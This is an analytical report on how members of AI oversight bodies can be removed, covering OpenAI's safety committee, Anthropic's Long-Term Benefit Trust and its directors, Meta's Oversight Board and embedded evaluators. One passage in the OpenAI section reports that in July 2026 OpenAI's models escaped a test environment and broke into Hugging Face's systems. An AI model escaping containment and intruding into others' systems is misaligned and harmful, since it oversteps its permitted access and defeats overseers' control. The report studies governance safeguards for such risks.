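Delaware law leaves committee seats to the board. If the default voting rules apply, six of the eleven directors are enough to hold a meeting, and four of those six could replace the committee's chair. Under the 2017 bylaws, any two directors could call a special meeting on 48 hours' notice. Those bylaws capped the board at seven members, so OpenAI has evidently amended them, and the current version may require more votes or longer notice.

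Under the 2017 rules, the board would need six signatures but no meeting to remove Kolter altogether. It could also wait until his annual term ended and elect someone else. The nine directors who also serve the company have more than enough votes to do either.

The chair can't sit on the company's board, so Christiano is the only current director who qualifies to succeed Kolter. One of the other nine could qualify by giving up a seat on the company's board, or the foundation could elect an outsider whom management prefers. The board might not need to replace Kolter at all. The power to stop a release belongs to the committee rather than its chair, so the board could add enough new members to outvote him. The memorandum doesn't bar Altman from joining the committee.

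Fiduciary duty is the main legal obstacle to removing Kolter for delaying a profitable model. The foundation's directors must act for its mission, and such a vote would breach that duty. Either attorney general could go to court over it. But Foley & Lardner (2024) note that Delaware judges nonprofit directors by standards developed for business corporations, under which courts usually defer to directors who acted in good faith. The board could say that it wanted a chair with more cybersecurity experience, and an attorney general would have to show that this was a pretext. By then the model might have been on sale for months. Kolter himself probably could not enforce the memorandum, because he is not a party to it.

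The chief executive has much firmer protection. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), the company adopted bylaws during the restructuring that require a vote of two-thirds of its nonemployee directors to dismiss him. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could do so. The change came to light in the trial of cofounder Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. David Schizer, a law professor at Columbia University, had analyzed the bylaws as Musk's expert witness.

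| Position | Who can remove | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation director | The foundation's directors | 6 of 11, if the 2017 rule still applies |
| Chair or member of the safety committee | The foundation's board | 4, at a meeting of 6, under Delaware's default rules |
| Company director | The foundation's board | 4, at a meeting of 6, under the same rules |
| Company director | The company's stockholders | Two-thirds, for at most a third of the board in twelve months |
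| Chief executive of the company | The company's nonemployee directors | Two-thirds, or 6 of 8 |

If these rules apply, removing the chief executive takes more votes than removing the person who can stop the company's models. The foundation could get around the two-thirds rule by first replacing the company's directors, but nearly all of them are also directors of the foundation.

### How OpenAI had kept its commitments by September 2026

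Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no pushback. He was still the chair that September, so he had not lost his position over the delays. This is encouraging, but OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed or for how long. A delay of a week would be weak evidence of how the board would react to a refusal.

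In September 2026, Not For Private Gain compared OpenAI's conduct with twenty of the commitments. It rated five as kept and presumed eight others were kept, mostly for lack of evidence either way. It considered three potentially broken: the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions, the duty to give the foundation adequate resources, and the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent. It rated the rest as partly kept, unclear or not yet due.

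Two of these criticisms concern how freely overseers can act even if nobody removes them. Not For Private Gain found no evidence that the foundation had any staff for overseeing the company, which leaves part-time directors to check the work of thousands of employees. It also counted six of the foundation's ten directors, before Christiano joined, as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of the six, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards in July. They run the digital bank Nubank and the bank BNY, which are both OpenAI customers. Directors with such ties may vote entirely on the merits, but Kolter's seat depends on them.

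The same critics asked whether the committee had known enough to act before the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about this or about earlier escapes. If nobody did, secure seats would not have helped it act. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation, but as of September, Not For Private Gain knew of no announced change to the foundation's governance rules.

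On September 9, Christiano (2026) announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he was joining the foundation's board and the safety committee. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on AI testing for the US government. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also stressed that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices in particular by joining.

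Christiano's appointment addressed one of the critics' complaints, that OpenAI had not yet named a second director who would serve only the foundation. The OpenAI Foundation gave him only a nonvoting observer's seat on the company's board and presented the appointment as building on its commitments to the attorneys general. It also argued that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". This responds in substance to the charge of weak oversight, but not to the questions about staff or directors' business ties. California's text calls for a "current" foundation director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025. But Christiano satisfies the rule's purpose, and Delaware's summary requires only that there be two such directors.

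Christiano's reputation may protect him better than any rule, because dismissing him after a dispute over a model would attract wide attention. But this protection is unreliable, since in 2023 the attention and pressure favored the chief executive, and directors left the board.

A stock offering could also weaken the foundation's control. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reported in July that the company might go public in 2027, and its finance chief told employees in August that it could happen sooner. Selling new shares would not give investors a vote on the committee, but it would shrink the foundation's stake, making it easier for other stockholders to remove company directors. Not For Private Gain estimates that a funding round in March 2026 may already have cut the stake to about 22 percent. With a stake that size, holders of 86 percent of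 the other shares could remove directors, down from 90 percent.

Except in some acquisitions, the company needs the foundation's written approval to weaken the Class N shares or create new shares that vote on directors. The critics have asked OpenAI to confirm that these rights, and the committee's contractual right to approve safety decisions, will survive an offering. But the memorandum also lets the foundation's board decide whether to give up the Class N shares. The attorneys general would probably get 21 days' notice, since giving up the shares would change who controls the company. Kolter and Christiano could vote against it, but the foundation's other nine directors all sit on the company's board, and the company would then be free of the foundation's control.

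## Who can remove Anthropic's trustees and the directors they elect?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's directors. Management and investors cannot remove those directors without cause, but the trust can apparently remove most of them at will. The trustees also have little protection from one another, because each depends on the others for reelection every year.

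The table covers the trustees, the Class T directors they elect (named after the trust's class of shares), and the board's safety and risk committee. A special rule applies to one Class T director, the seventh member of the board.

| Position | Who appoints | Who removes | Grounds | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee | The trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | The trustees, by not reelecting her | None needed at the end of a term | One year |
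| Class T director (three seats) | The trust | The trust | Apparently none needed | Probably one year |
| Seventh director (the fourth Class T seat) | The trust, if the board's nominating committee consents | The trust, if the same committee consents | Apparently none needed | Probably one year |
| Safety and risk committee member | The board, by default | The board, by default | None needed by default | No fixed term by default |

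### Five trustees on one-year terms

An ordinary trust holds property for beneficiaries, such as someone's children, who can sue the trustees for mismanaging it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of particular people. Anthropic explained in 2023 that the trust shares the company's purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trustees must use their powers to make the company balance its stockholders' financial interests with this purpose and the interests of those its conduct affects.

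Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reports that the trustees have elected new members since then and consult Anthropic when they do. The company's 2023 statement sets one-year terms but gives no rule for removing a trustee before her term ends. Her colleagues hardly need one, because a majority can wait at most a year for her term to end and then elect someone else without giving a reason.

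A trustee is still better protected than an employee whose boss decides every year whether to reappoint her. Her fellow trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and don't work for it. But they also advise its leaders on critical decisions, as Anthropic noted when a new trustee joined in 2026, so they may value good relations with the company. A trustee who keeps pressing for a confrontation could lose her seat for that alone.

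A trustee can't act without her colleagues. The trust's power comes from one Class T share, which the trustees vote as a unit, so a trustee in the minority has no vote of her own to cast for or against a director. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a reverse split in September 2026 turned every thousand of the trust's shares into one.

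Courts can generally remove a trustee for a serious breach of trust, but a purpose trust like Anthropic's has no beneficiaries to bring the case. The trust agreement reportedly gives that role to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, which makes the company one of the few parties that can take the trustees who oversee it to court. Some outside analysts suspect that this clause gives the company or its investors a way to disempower the trustees, though the right to enforce the trust's terms does not allow them to dismiss a trustee for disagreeing.

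Of the first five trustees, only Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust, still serves. Paul Christiano, another of the five, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. Two more, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, had finished their terms by January 2026. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, became a trustee that month. He was still a trustee in July, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. He had left by October, and UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* lists the trustees without him and gives no reason for his departure.

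Nothing suggests the trustees pushed any of these people out. But outsiders would find it hard to tell if they had, because a trustee's departure looks the same whether her colleagues declined to reelect her or she wanted to leave.

### How the stock offering divided the votes

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and amended it several times over the following weeks. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), and trading began on November 19. An offering closes when the underwriters deliver the shares and receive payment. The first reports of the debut came too early to confirm the closing, but it normally takes only a few days, so the offering has almost certainly closed.

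The closing matters because it brought the new voting structure into force. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, describes five classes of shares:

- Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each.
- Class N shares normally carry no votes. Their holders are mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google.
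- The single Class T share belongs to the trust. It elects and removes the Class T directors and has no vote on general stockholder matters.
- The single Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders set up. It carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors.
- Class E shares go to employees other than the co-founders and carry votes only on "certain limited matters".

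Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the original October filing, gives nearly the same description, so the company did not change the basic division of power while it was seeking investors.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, controls the Class F share jointly with Anthropic's six other founders. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, and any four can decide, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, Lichtenberg explains. One of the other founders is Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president and the chair of its board.

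Anthropic justifies the founders' control by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, The Straits Times). *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, a Los Angeles Times commentary (2026), objects that public stockholders have no say in running the company and must trust the founders to do right.

The same structure, however, protects a Class T director well against outside pressure. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, but neither they nor the founders' share has a vote on her seat. Only the trust can remove her without cause, so she would keep her seat even if every founder and public stockholder wanted her out.

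With 50.1 percent of the general votes, the founders might be able to remove a trust-elected director for cause, but the trust could normally choose her successor.

### The seventh director

Press accounts differ on how many directors the trust controls. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that it controls four of the seven seats. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, which is more detailed, reports that the trust fills three seats directly and the other stockholders fill three more. The trust nominates the seventh director, but nobody can appoint or remove her without the board's nominating committee's consent.

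Both accounts can be right if the seventh director is formally a Class T director whose seat has an extra condition. The prospectus allows for such a condition, because it describes the trust as only "generally" having the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors.

La Nación reports that the founders are expected to control the nominating committee. Nasdaq companies must normally keep executives off this committee, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company", meaning that a single holder or group controls the election of its directors. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. Her presence alone doesn't give the founders control, and the board may be able to change the committee's membership by majority vote. If so, the seventh director could help choose the committee members who decide whether the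 trust may remove that director.

Suppose the board votes four to three to release a model that the trustees consider unsafe. If one of the three directors the trust can freely appoint voted for the release, the trust can replace her, and her successor can help reverse the decision. If the deciding vote came from the seventh director, the trust has to ask the nominating committee to replace her, and the founders can probably refuse. The trust is therefore weakest against the director most likely to decide a close dispute. If she resigned and her seat stayed empty, the board would be split three to three and couldn't overrule management.

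Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, draws a similar conclusion in La Nación's report. He says the trustees can't make the directors' decisions for them, and may be unable to remove a majority of the board if they disagree with those decisions.

The rule makes the seventh director the only one with any protection from the trust. She can defy the trustees as long as the nominating committee supports her, and the founders as long as the trust supports her. Unlike a for-cause rule, though, this one lets the trust and the committee together remove her without giving a reason. That may suit a tie-breaker, who must be acceptable to both sides, but it also gives the founders a say over a seat that is supposed to complete the trust's majority.

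The trust can't dismiss the chief executive either, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. It would have to appoint directors willing to do so. If a simple majority is enough, dismissing him takes four votes, and the trust can be sure of only three.

After OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He said it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The consent rule makes his assurance more credible, because a trust at odds with the founders would struggle to assemble a majority against the chief executive. For the same reason, the trust is a weaker check on the chief executive than its majority of the seats suggests.

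On the day of the debut, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make AI systems safe and not to bend to "business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If he keeps that promise, the trust may never need to test its power over the seventh seat.

### The safety and risk committee

KSL reports that the two members of the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic announced that the trust appointed Narasimhan to the board. But under Delaware's default rules, the board can replace a committee member without cause.

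A committee member whom the trust appointed can therefore lose her seat in two ways. The trust can remove her from the board, which also removes her from the committee, or her fellow directors can take her off the committee while she remains a director. Four votes are enough when all seven directors attend, so the three directors whom the founders can elect need only the seventh director's support. The trust cannot directly restore her committee seat. It can only replace directors, and the three it can replace freely probably voted to keep her.

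Anthropic's charter or bylaws could require a larger majority for such a change. Without that requirement, a committee of two is especially easy to weaken, because the board can add three members who could outvote the original two.

### Should the trust need cause to remove its own directors?

The trust's power to remove at will the directors it elects is central to Anthropic's design. Anthropic argued in 2023 that corporate law makes directors accountable only to stockholders, which pushes them to put stockholders' financial interests first. It wanted most of the board to answer to somebody with different priorities, so it created what it called "a different kind of stockholder". Under this design, a director should know that the trust can replace her if she ignores the public purpose.

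A for-cause rule would weaken this threat. In *Loew's*, the Delaware court held that failing to cooperate with the company's president was not cause for removing a director. By the same reasoning, approving releases that the trustees consider reckless would probably not be cause. If the trust needed cause, a director who gradually came to side with management could keep her seat until her term ended.

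The argument for protecting the directors starts from the weak position of the trustees who elect them. Trustees serve for one year, they consult Anthropic about new colleagues, and most of the original group has already left. If three cautious trustees were replaced by three who trusted management completely, the new majority could presumably remove all three directors it controls at once. Those directors would have no right to finish their terms, even if they had done exactly what the previous trustees wanted.

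Protecting the trustees seems the better answer. They are further from the company than the directors, have no financial interest in its success and make far fewer decisions, so being able to dismiss them quickly matters less. With longer terms, they could still hold directors to account, and no single year's elections could replace all the trustees. Anthropic kept the arrangement flexible in 2023 mainly because it was an experiment and might need correcting. That reason was more persuasive for a new structure at a private company than it is for one that helps control a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

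Removal rules also matter less if the trustees don't want to use their power. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. In late October 2026 the trustees were Shah, the former central banker Ben Bernanke, the physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The fifth seat was empty. The four may judge safety questions well with expert advice, but none of them has the background in AI alignment that Christiano brought to the original group. Four trustees can also split evenly, and if removing a director takes a majority, a tie leaves the director in place.

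### Who can change or end the trust

A secure seat on the trust would give a trustee little protection if someone could abolish the trust or take away its powers. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes three ways to change the arrangement that Anthropic made in 2023. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could make changes without the trustees' consent.

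Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe". It argued that few people get something like the trust right on the first try, and that stockholders needed a remedy if the trustees misused their power. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained influence over the board, because the company would have more experience by then and the stakes would be higher. But the failsafe is also an indirect way to remove a trustee, and stockholders who can rewrite the trust's terms may not need to show that she did anything wrong.

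According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Anthropic's charter entitled the trustees to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the company. The notice right does not include a veto. It is useful mainly because the trustees could replace some of the directors before the board acts.

The offering changed who can use this kind of failsafe. Suppose changing the trust takes 85 percent of the votes on general matters. The founders' share supplies 50.1 percent, so they need another 34.9 percent, or about 70 percent of the remaining votes. They already have some of these through their Class A shares, which total about 1.7 billion based on figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Investors cannot reach the threshold without the founders because they have less than half of the votes.

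If the failsafe counts votes in this way, nobody can override the trustees without the founders' support, and no other group has this veto. The trust is therefore safe from investors acting alone, but less safe from an alliance between the founders and large investors, which is most likely to form when the trust has blocked something profitable.

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This would help explain why Anthropic created a class of employee shares that have no economic value and carry votes only on limited matters, which the company's summary doesn't list.

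Requiring employees' support could restrain the founders. Many people joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety, and they might refuse to help dismantle the trust. But management can usually fire employees, many of whom own stock that could lose value if the trust delayed a major release. If Anthropic's employees sided with the chief executive, as most of OpenAI's did in 2023, their votes would make it easier to remove a check on management.

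The prospectus also provides for the possibility that the trust loses its Class T share. KSL reports that Anthropic says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and that the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose. Someone else would then control the Class T directors' seats, and could presumably remove them as easily as the trust can now.

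### What changes when the founders leave

The Class F share has no fixed expiry date, but it depends on the founders staying involved. Lichtenberg reports that it lapses once the number of founders in Founder LLC, originally seven, has been below three for 90 days. According to an account of the final prospectus in Libnanews' *Anthropic*, another 450 days pass before the company takes the share back without paying for it. If both periods apply in full, the share would last about a year and a half after the number fell below three. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, could end it sooner.

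Public stockholders would then fill the board seats that the founders' votes decide today. The trust would keep its own seats as long as it held the Class T share. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company in practice, because no other stockholder would then have comparable power.

KSL reports that the board would also become classified, with directors divided into three groups of similar size and serving three-year terms. Reuters presents this as a defense against hostile takeovers, but it could also protect directors from removal by the trust. If Anthropic's charter places the Class T directors in these groups and does not waive the usual protection of a classified board, the trust would need cause to remove them during their terms.

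A newly elected director could then disagree with the trustees for almost three years and keep her seat. The trust would have more influence over Anthropic than ever, but it could no longer quickly replace its directors if they approved a model that it considered dangerous. The trustees would still face reelection every year, unless someone had changed their terms by then.

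## Can members of an outside oversight board be protected?

A company can protect the members of an outside board well because no statute governs their removal, so the founding documents can set almost any rule. The fullest example is Meta's Oversight Board, whose members can be removed early only for breaking a code of conduct, not for their decisions about content. But Meta chooses the trustees who apply this rule, can make those trustees resign without cause during about half of their time in office, and can let the board's funding run out.

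### The chain from Meta to the members

Meta's Oversight Board rules on posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and advises Meta on its policies. Meta created the Oversight Board Trust in Delaware in October 2019. It is a purpose trust, like Anthropic's, but it has no say in who sits on Meta's board of directors. The Oversight Board (2025) trust agreement, last amended in December 2025, keeps the basic arrangement of 2023, in which Meta funds the trust and appoints its trustees, and the trustees manage the limited liability company (LLC) that has contracts with the Oversight Board's members. The trust has three to six individual trustees and a corporate trustee, which is a bank or trust company that holds the money.

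According to the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed*, the six individual trustees in 2025 included a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court and a former dean of Yale Law School.

Meta had more influence over the choice of the first members than it has over the choice of new ones. Under the Oversight Board (2023) charter, Meta picked the first co-chairs and then chose the other members jointly with them. Now a committee of members proposes candidates and the whole board votes on them. Under the Oversight Board (2025) bylaws, the trustees have 30 days to appoint or reject each one. The bylaws don't fix the number of seats, but Meta cannot add friendlier members to outvote critical ones, because every candidate needs the support of a majority of the existing board.

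### When a member can lose her seat

Members still serve three-year terms, up to the nine-year limit, but the bylaws make renewal nearly automatic. The trustees approve every member who wants another term and has fulfilled her contract. This rule would have helped the hypothetical reviewer who softened her report because an executive was about to decide on her reappointment. But the rule may be weaker than it looks, because the trust agreement, which ranks above the bylaws, allows a decision "not to retain a Board Member for an additional term" and requires only that the trustees consent to it.

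During her term, a member can be removed only if the trustees, acting as managers of the LLC, find that she violated the code of conduct. The bylaws are inconsistent about whether the other members must agree. One article requires a two-thirds vote of the other members, while another lets the trustees act on their own or at the request of the board, its executive director or the public. The Oversight Board's charter gives the power to the trustees and mentions no vote in its passage on removal. Because the charter ranks above the bylaws, the trustees can probably act alone. The bylaws also require the trustees to consent to the managers' decisions, but this adds little protection because the trustees are the managers.

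The Oversight Board's charter and bylaws both prohibit removing a member over her content decisions, so voting against Meta in every case would not be cause for removal. These rules are clearer than Delaware's statute on directors, which doesn't define cause.

The code of conduct is much less precise, and its introduction describes it as "not exhaustive". Members are told to avoid "even the appearance of impropriety", in their private lives as well as at work, to be collegial and to keep the board's business confidential. Suppose a member believes that Meta withheld important data in a case, and tells a journalist. The trustees cannot remove her for her vote in the case, but they could treat the conversation as a breach of confidentiality. They decide whether a member has given cause for removal, and they can also largely decide what counts as cause, because they can rewrite most of the code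 without asking the members or Meta. They need consent only to change the parts on conflicts of interest, dealings with government officials and disqualification.

The members' best protection is their veto over changes to the Oversight Board's charter. Any change needs the agreement of Meta, most of the trustees and most of the members, so Meta and the trustees cannot repeal the rule against removing members for their content decisions unless most members agree. Meta and the trustees can change the version of that rule in the bylaws without the members' agreement, but no bylaw may contradict the charter.

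Even this veto may have a gap. Under the trust agreement, the trustees use the Oversight Board's charter and bylaws as "guidelines". The LLC's agreement also ranks above the charter and bylaws, and it covers ending members' contracts. If it allowed the LLC to end a contract on broader grounds than a breach of the code, those grounds would prevail.

The three to five co-chairs, who lead the committees that select cases and propose new members, have weaker protection in that role. The LLC's managers can remove a co-chair from the role without any stated cause, though she stays on the board as an ordinary member.

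### How Meta can replace the trustees

Meta has no power to remove a member, but it has considerable power over the trustees who do. A trustee's first term lasts two years and each later term lasts three, with no limit on their number. Meta can direct a trustee to resign, "with or without cause", during the last six months of any term. It can also do so early in each renewed term, apparently for the first twelve months. (The published copy prints this period as "sixtwelve (612)" months, which suggests that an amendment replaced six with twelve.)

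On that reading, Meta can't dismiss a new trustee without cause during her first eighteen months. It can during the next eighteen, and the two periods alternate for as long as she serves. No protected period lasts longer than eighteen months, so Meta could replace all six trustees within that time without giving a reason. If an amendment did lengthen the period, the trustees must have agreed to weaken their own position, because the agreement can't be changed without their consent.

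Meta can also remove a trustee at any time if somebody has formally accused her of gross negligence, willful misconduct, reckless indifference or a serious crime. A complaint filed with law enforcement in any country is enough, even if it is false or never leads to a charge. Anyone with a grievance against a trustee, including Meta, could therefore end her protection from removal by filing a complaint.

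| Position | Who appoints | Who can remove early | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee | Meta | Meta | None needed for about half of her service; otherwise a formal accusation, indictment or conviction |
| Trustee | Meta | A majority of the trustees, without her vote | None needed |
| Co-chair | The LLC's managers, from the board's choice | The LLC's managers | None stated |
| Member | The trustees, from candidates the board approves | The trustees | Breach of the code of conduct |

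With six trustees in office, removing one requires the votes of four of the other five. Meta also designates the chair, whose vote normally breaks ties, such as a three-to-three split over whether to consent to a member's removal. Meta can remove the chair from that role only if a majority of the other trustees agree.

The trustees have more protection against lawsuits. Delaware allows the founder of a purpose trust to change, and in some cases eliminate, trustees' usual duties (Business Law Today, 2019). Under Meta's version, a trustee is generally liable for a mistake only if there is clear and convincing evidence of bad faith or reckless indifference. Meta could not easily intimidate a trustee by threatening to sue, but it could end her appointment, which pays $200,000 a year, adjusted for inflation since 2019.

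If Meta wanted to remove a particular member, it could therefore appoint trustees who shared its view of her and wait for them to find a breach of the code. This would be slow and conspicuous, and trustees who removed her over her decisions would violate the Oversight Board's charter. The rule makes it harder to punish a member quickly, but it depends on trustees who have no comparable protection.

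### What Meta has paid and what happens when the money runs out

Meta gave the trust $130 million when it was founded, and the Oversight Board later announced another $150 million. Both grants are irrevocable, so Meta cannot take the money back and the trustees may spend it only on the trust's purpose. Meta therefore cannot punish a decision by withholding funding until this money runs out, whereas a company that paid its overseers monthly could do so within weeks.

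In 2024 Meta promised its Oversight Board at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters figures cited in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026). Tolomia also cites a total of more than $280 million received since the board began. The first two grants total $280 million, so it's unclear how much of the later money her figure includes.

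Meta has almost no duty to provide more funding. The bylaws promise at least six years of funding in advance, a period that ended in 2025 if it began with the trust. The trust agreement requires no further contributions, except that Meta must cover certain insurance premiums if the trust can't. The trustees may recommend another grant, but Meta can refuse it in its "sole and absolute discretion". Refusing would be like declining to renew every member's term at once, and Meta would not have to criticize any member or prove that she had broken the code.

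Budget cuts can weaken an oversight board even when nobody tries to remove its members. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told members it might stop funding the board after 2028. Meta had already cut the board's funding significantly in 2026 and signaled further cuts in 2027 and 2028. Staff were expecting another round of layoffs. Members who keep their seats but lose the staff who research and prepare their cases will get less done.

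A month later, co-chair Paolo Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had agreed to add enough money to fund the board's operations through 2028. Tolomia reports that Meta did not disclose the amount, but MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* cites Reuters as putting it at $13 million. If that sum is for 2028 alone, it is less than half of the yearly minimum Meta promised in 2024. Tolomia, citing the technology news site Engadget, reports that only half of the money for 2028 had reached the board by late May.

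A member who begins a three-year term in January 2027 may serve until January 2030, more than a year after the secured funding ends. Her right to the seat gives her little protection if the LLC can no longer pay her or anyone else. The trustees could then declare that the trust's purpose was impossible to fulfill. Meta and the trustees would together choose organizations that protect free expression to receive any remaining money, so Meta would not get a refund for closing the board.

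The obvious remedy is a second source of income, and the board has tried to find one by offering its services to AI companies. Meta has not moved forward with the idea, which would require changes to the board's legal documents. Other American companies are already allowed to pay into the trust, but its purpose is limited to content on online platforms, which excludes, for example, whether an AI model is safe to release. Changing that purpose requires Meta's consent. Meta can therefore reduce its own payments and also stop the board from replacing them with income from a new kind of work.

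Platformer attributes the possible end of Meta's funding for the board to shifting priorities and budget pressures. The funding cuts came the year after members sharply criticized the company, in April 2025, for ending fact-checking in the United States and loosening its rules on subjects such as immigration, but none of this shows that Meta is punishing the board. The members still know that the company they criticize will decide whether the board has money in 2029.

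### The board's record

Yoshino and Lemos give the board's own count of its work, which is more than 200 decisions that Meta had to follow and more than 300 recommendations. Meta adopted about 75 percent of the recommendations in whole or in part. That is a high figure for advice that a company is free to reject, but it is hard to interpret because partial adoption counts as a success, even if Meta took the easy part, and a small change to a policy's wording may count as much as a new policy.

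Critics point to the larger questions on which Meta has not followed the board. Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* reported in September 2026 that Meta had made few changes to its labels for AI-generated content and had not agreed to many of the board's recent recommendations on them. The same month, Meta began testing Community Notes, which lets users add context to misleading posts, in 16 Latin American countries, where it hopes the notes will replace professional fact-checkers. The board had already warned about the risks of expanding the system worldwide, and it repeated that the notes were not an adequate replacement.

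*Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, a report by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times, calls the board "quasi-independent" because Meta funds it. AFP is one of the fact-checkers that Meta pays, so it has an interest in the dispute. Academic critics have accused the board of avoiding controversial decisions.

The charge of timidity is hard to reconcile with the board's conduct in 2026. Its members criticized Meta's rules on AI content and its plans for fact-checking while their own funding was uncertain. On October 20 the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued another statement, this time about Meta's handling of elections and of a protest account on Instagram. Secure terms may have helped members speak freely, though many also have other careers to fall back on. Their tenure did not give them the power to make Meta follow their advice.

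Meta can also limit what the board reviews. It cannot take away an authority the board already has unless two-thirds of the members agree, which is a stronger safeguard than OpenAI's safety committee is known to have. But Meta decides whether the board can review new features and services, and the board still cannot review posts on WhatsApp. As Meta launches new products, the board can end up covering a smaller share of the company's decisions even if it keeps all its powers. An AI company could similarly give its board a veto over today's models, then release the next ones under a product name the veto doesn't cover.

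### Closing a board or going around it

Overseers at Google and Axon lost their influence without any removal procedure. Google closed its external council within about a week in 2019 because of protests over the appointments of Kay Coles James, the president of a right-wing think tank, and Dyan Gibbens, the chief executive of a drone company.

A rule allowing removal only for cause would not have protected James and Gibbens, because Google closed the whole council. The rule might even have made the closure more likely. Holding unpopular views is not misconduct, so Google could not have removed the two members and kept the rest, and closing the council would have been its only quick way to satisfy the protesters.

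Axon's ethics board had been working for three years when all but two of its members resigned in June 2022 over a drone plan that the company had not consulted them about. Nobody had threatened to remove them, and they could presumably have kept giving advice that the company felt free to ignore. Their resignations made the dispute public but left almost nobody on the board to object to Axon's next product.

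The members of Google's council and Axon's board needed other kinds of protection. A separate legal entity with its own money would have prevented Google from closing its council within a week, as Meta's trust prevents Meta from simply dissolving the Oversight Board. Axon's board needed a right to be consulted before the company committed itself in public. Meta's bylaws require it to answer its board, but only about decisions it has already made. It has seven days to carry out a ruling on a post and sixty days to respond publicly to a recommendation. Those responses would come too late for an AI model that thousands of customers had already started using.

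### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside specialists who examine a company's AI systems from inside the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for them in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. Like an outside board member, an embedded evaluator doesn't work for the company, but she depends on it every day, as an employee reviewer does, for access to its models, computers and staff.

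An outside board member's security depends on the contract between the AI company and the organization that employs her, because a public pledge gives her no right to stay. Unless that contract includes special terms, the company is in the stronger position on all three questions that affect her tenure.

An AI company chooses the members of an outside oversight board, at least indirectly, because nobody can examine its unreleased models without its permission. If the company selects an organization, which then selects the individual members, the company can't simply ask for someone more agreeable. But it can still favor organizations known for mild reports, especially if it also pays them.

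When a member of an outside oversight board works for a contractor, either the AI company or her employer can end her work. The AI company can switch off her accounts and cancel her building pass within minutes. Her employer can move her to another project, and may want to if it fears that her findings will cost it the contract. Removal protection in her employment contract would bind only her employer, so she, or her employer on her behalf, would also need a similar promise from the AI company.

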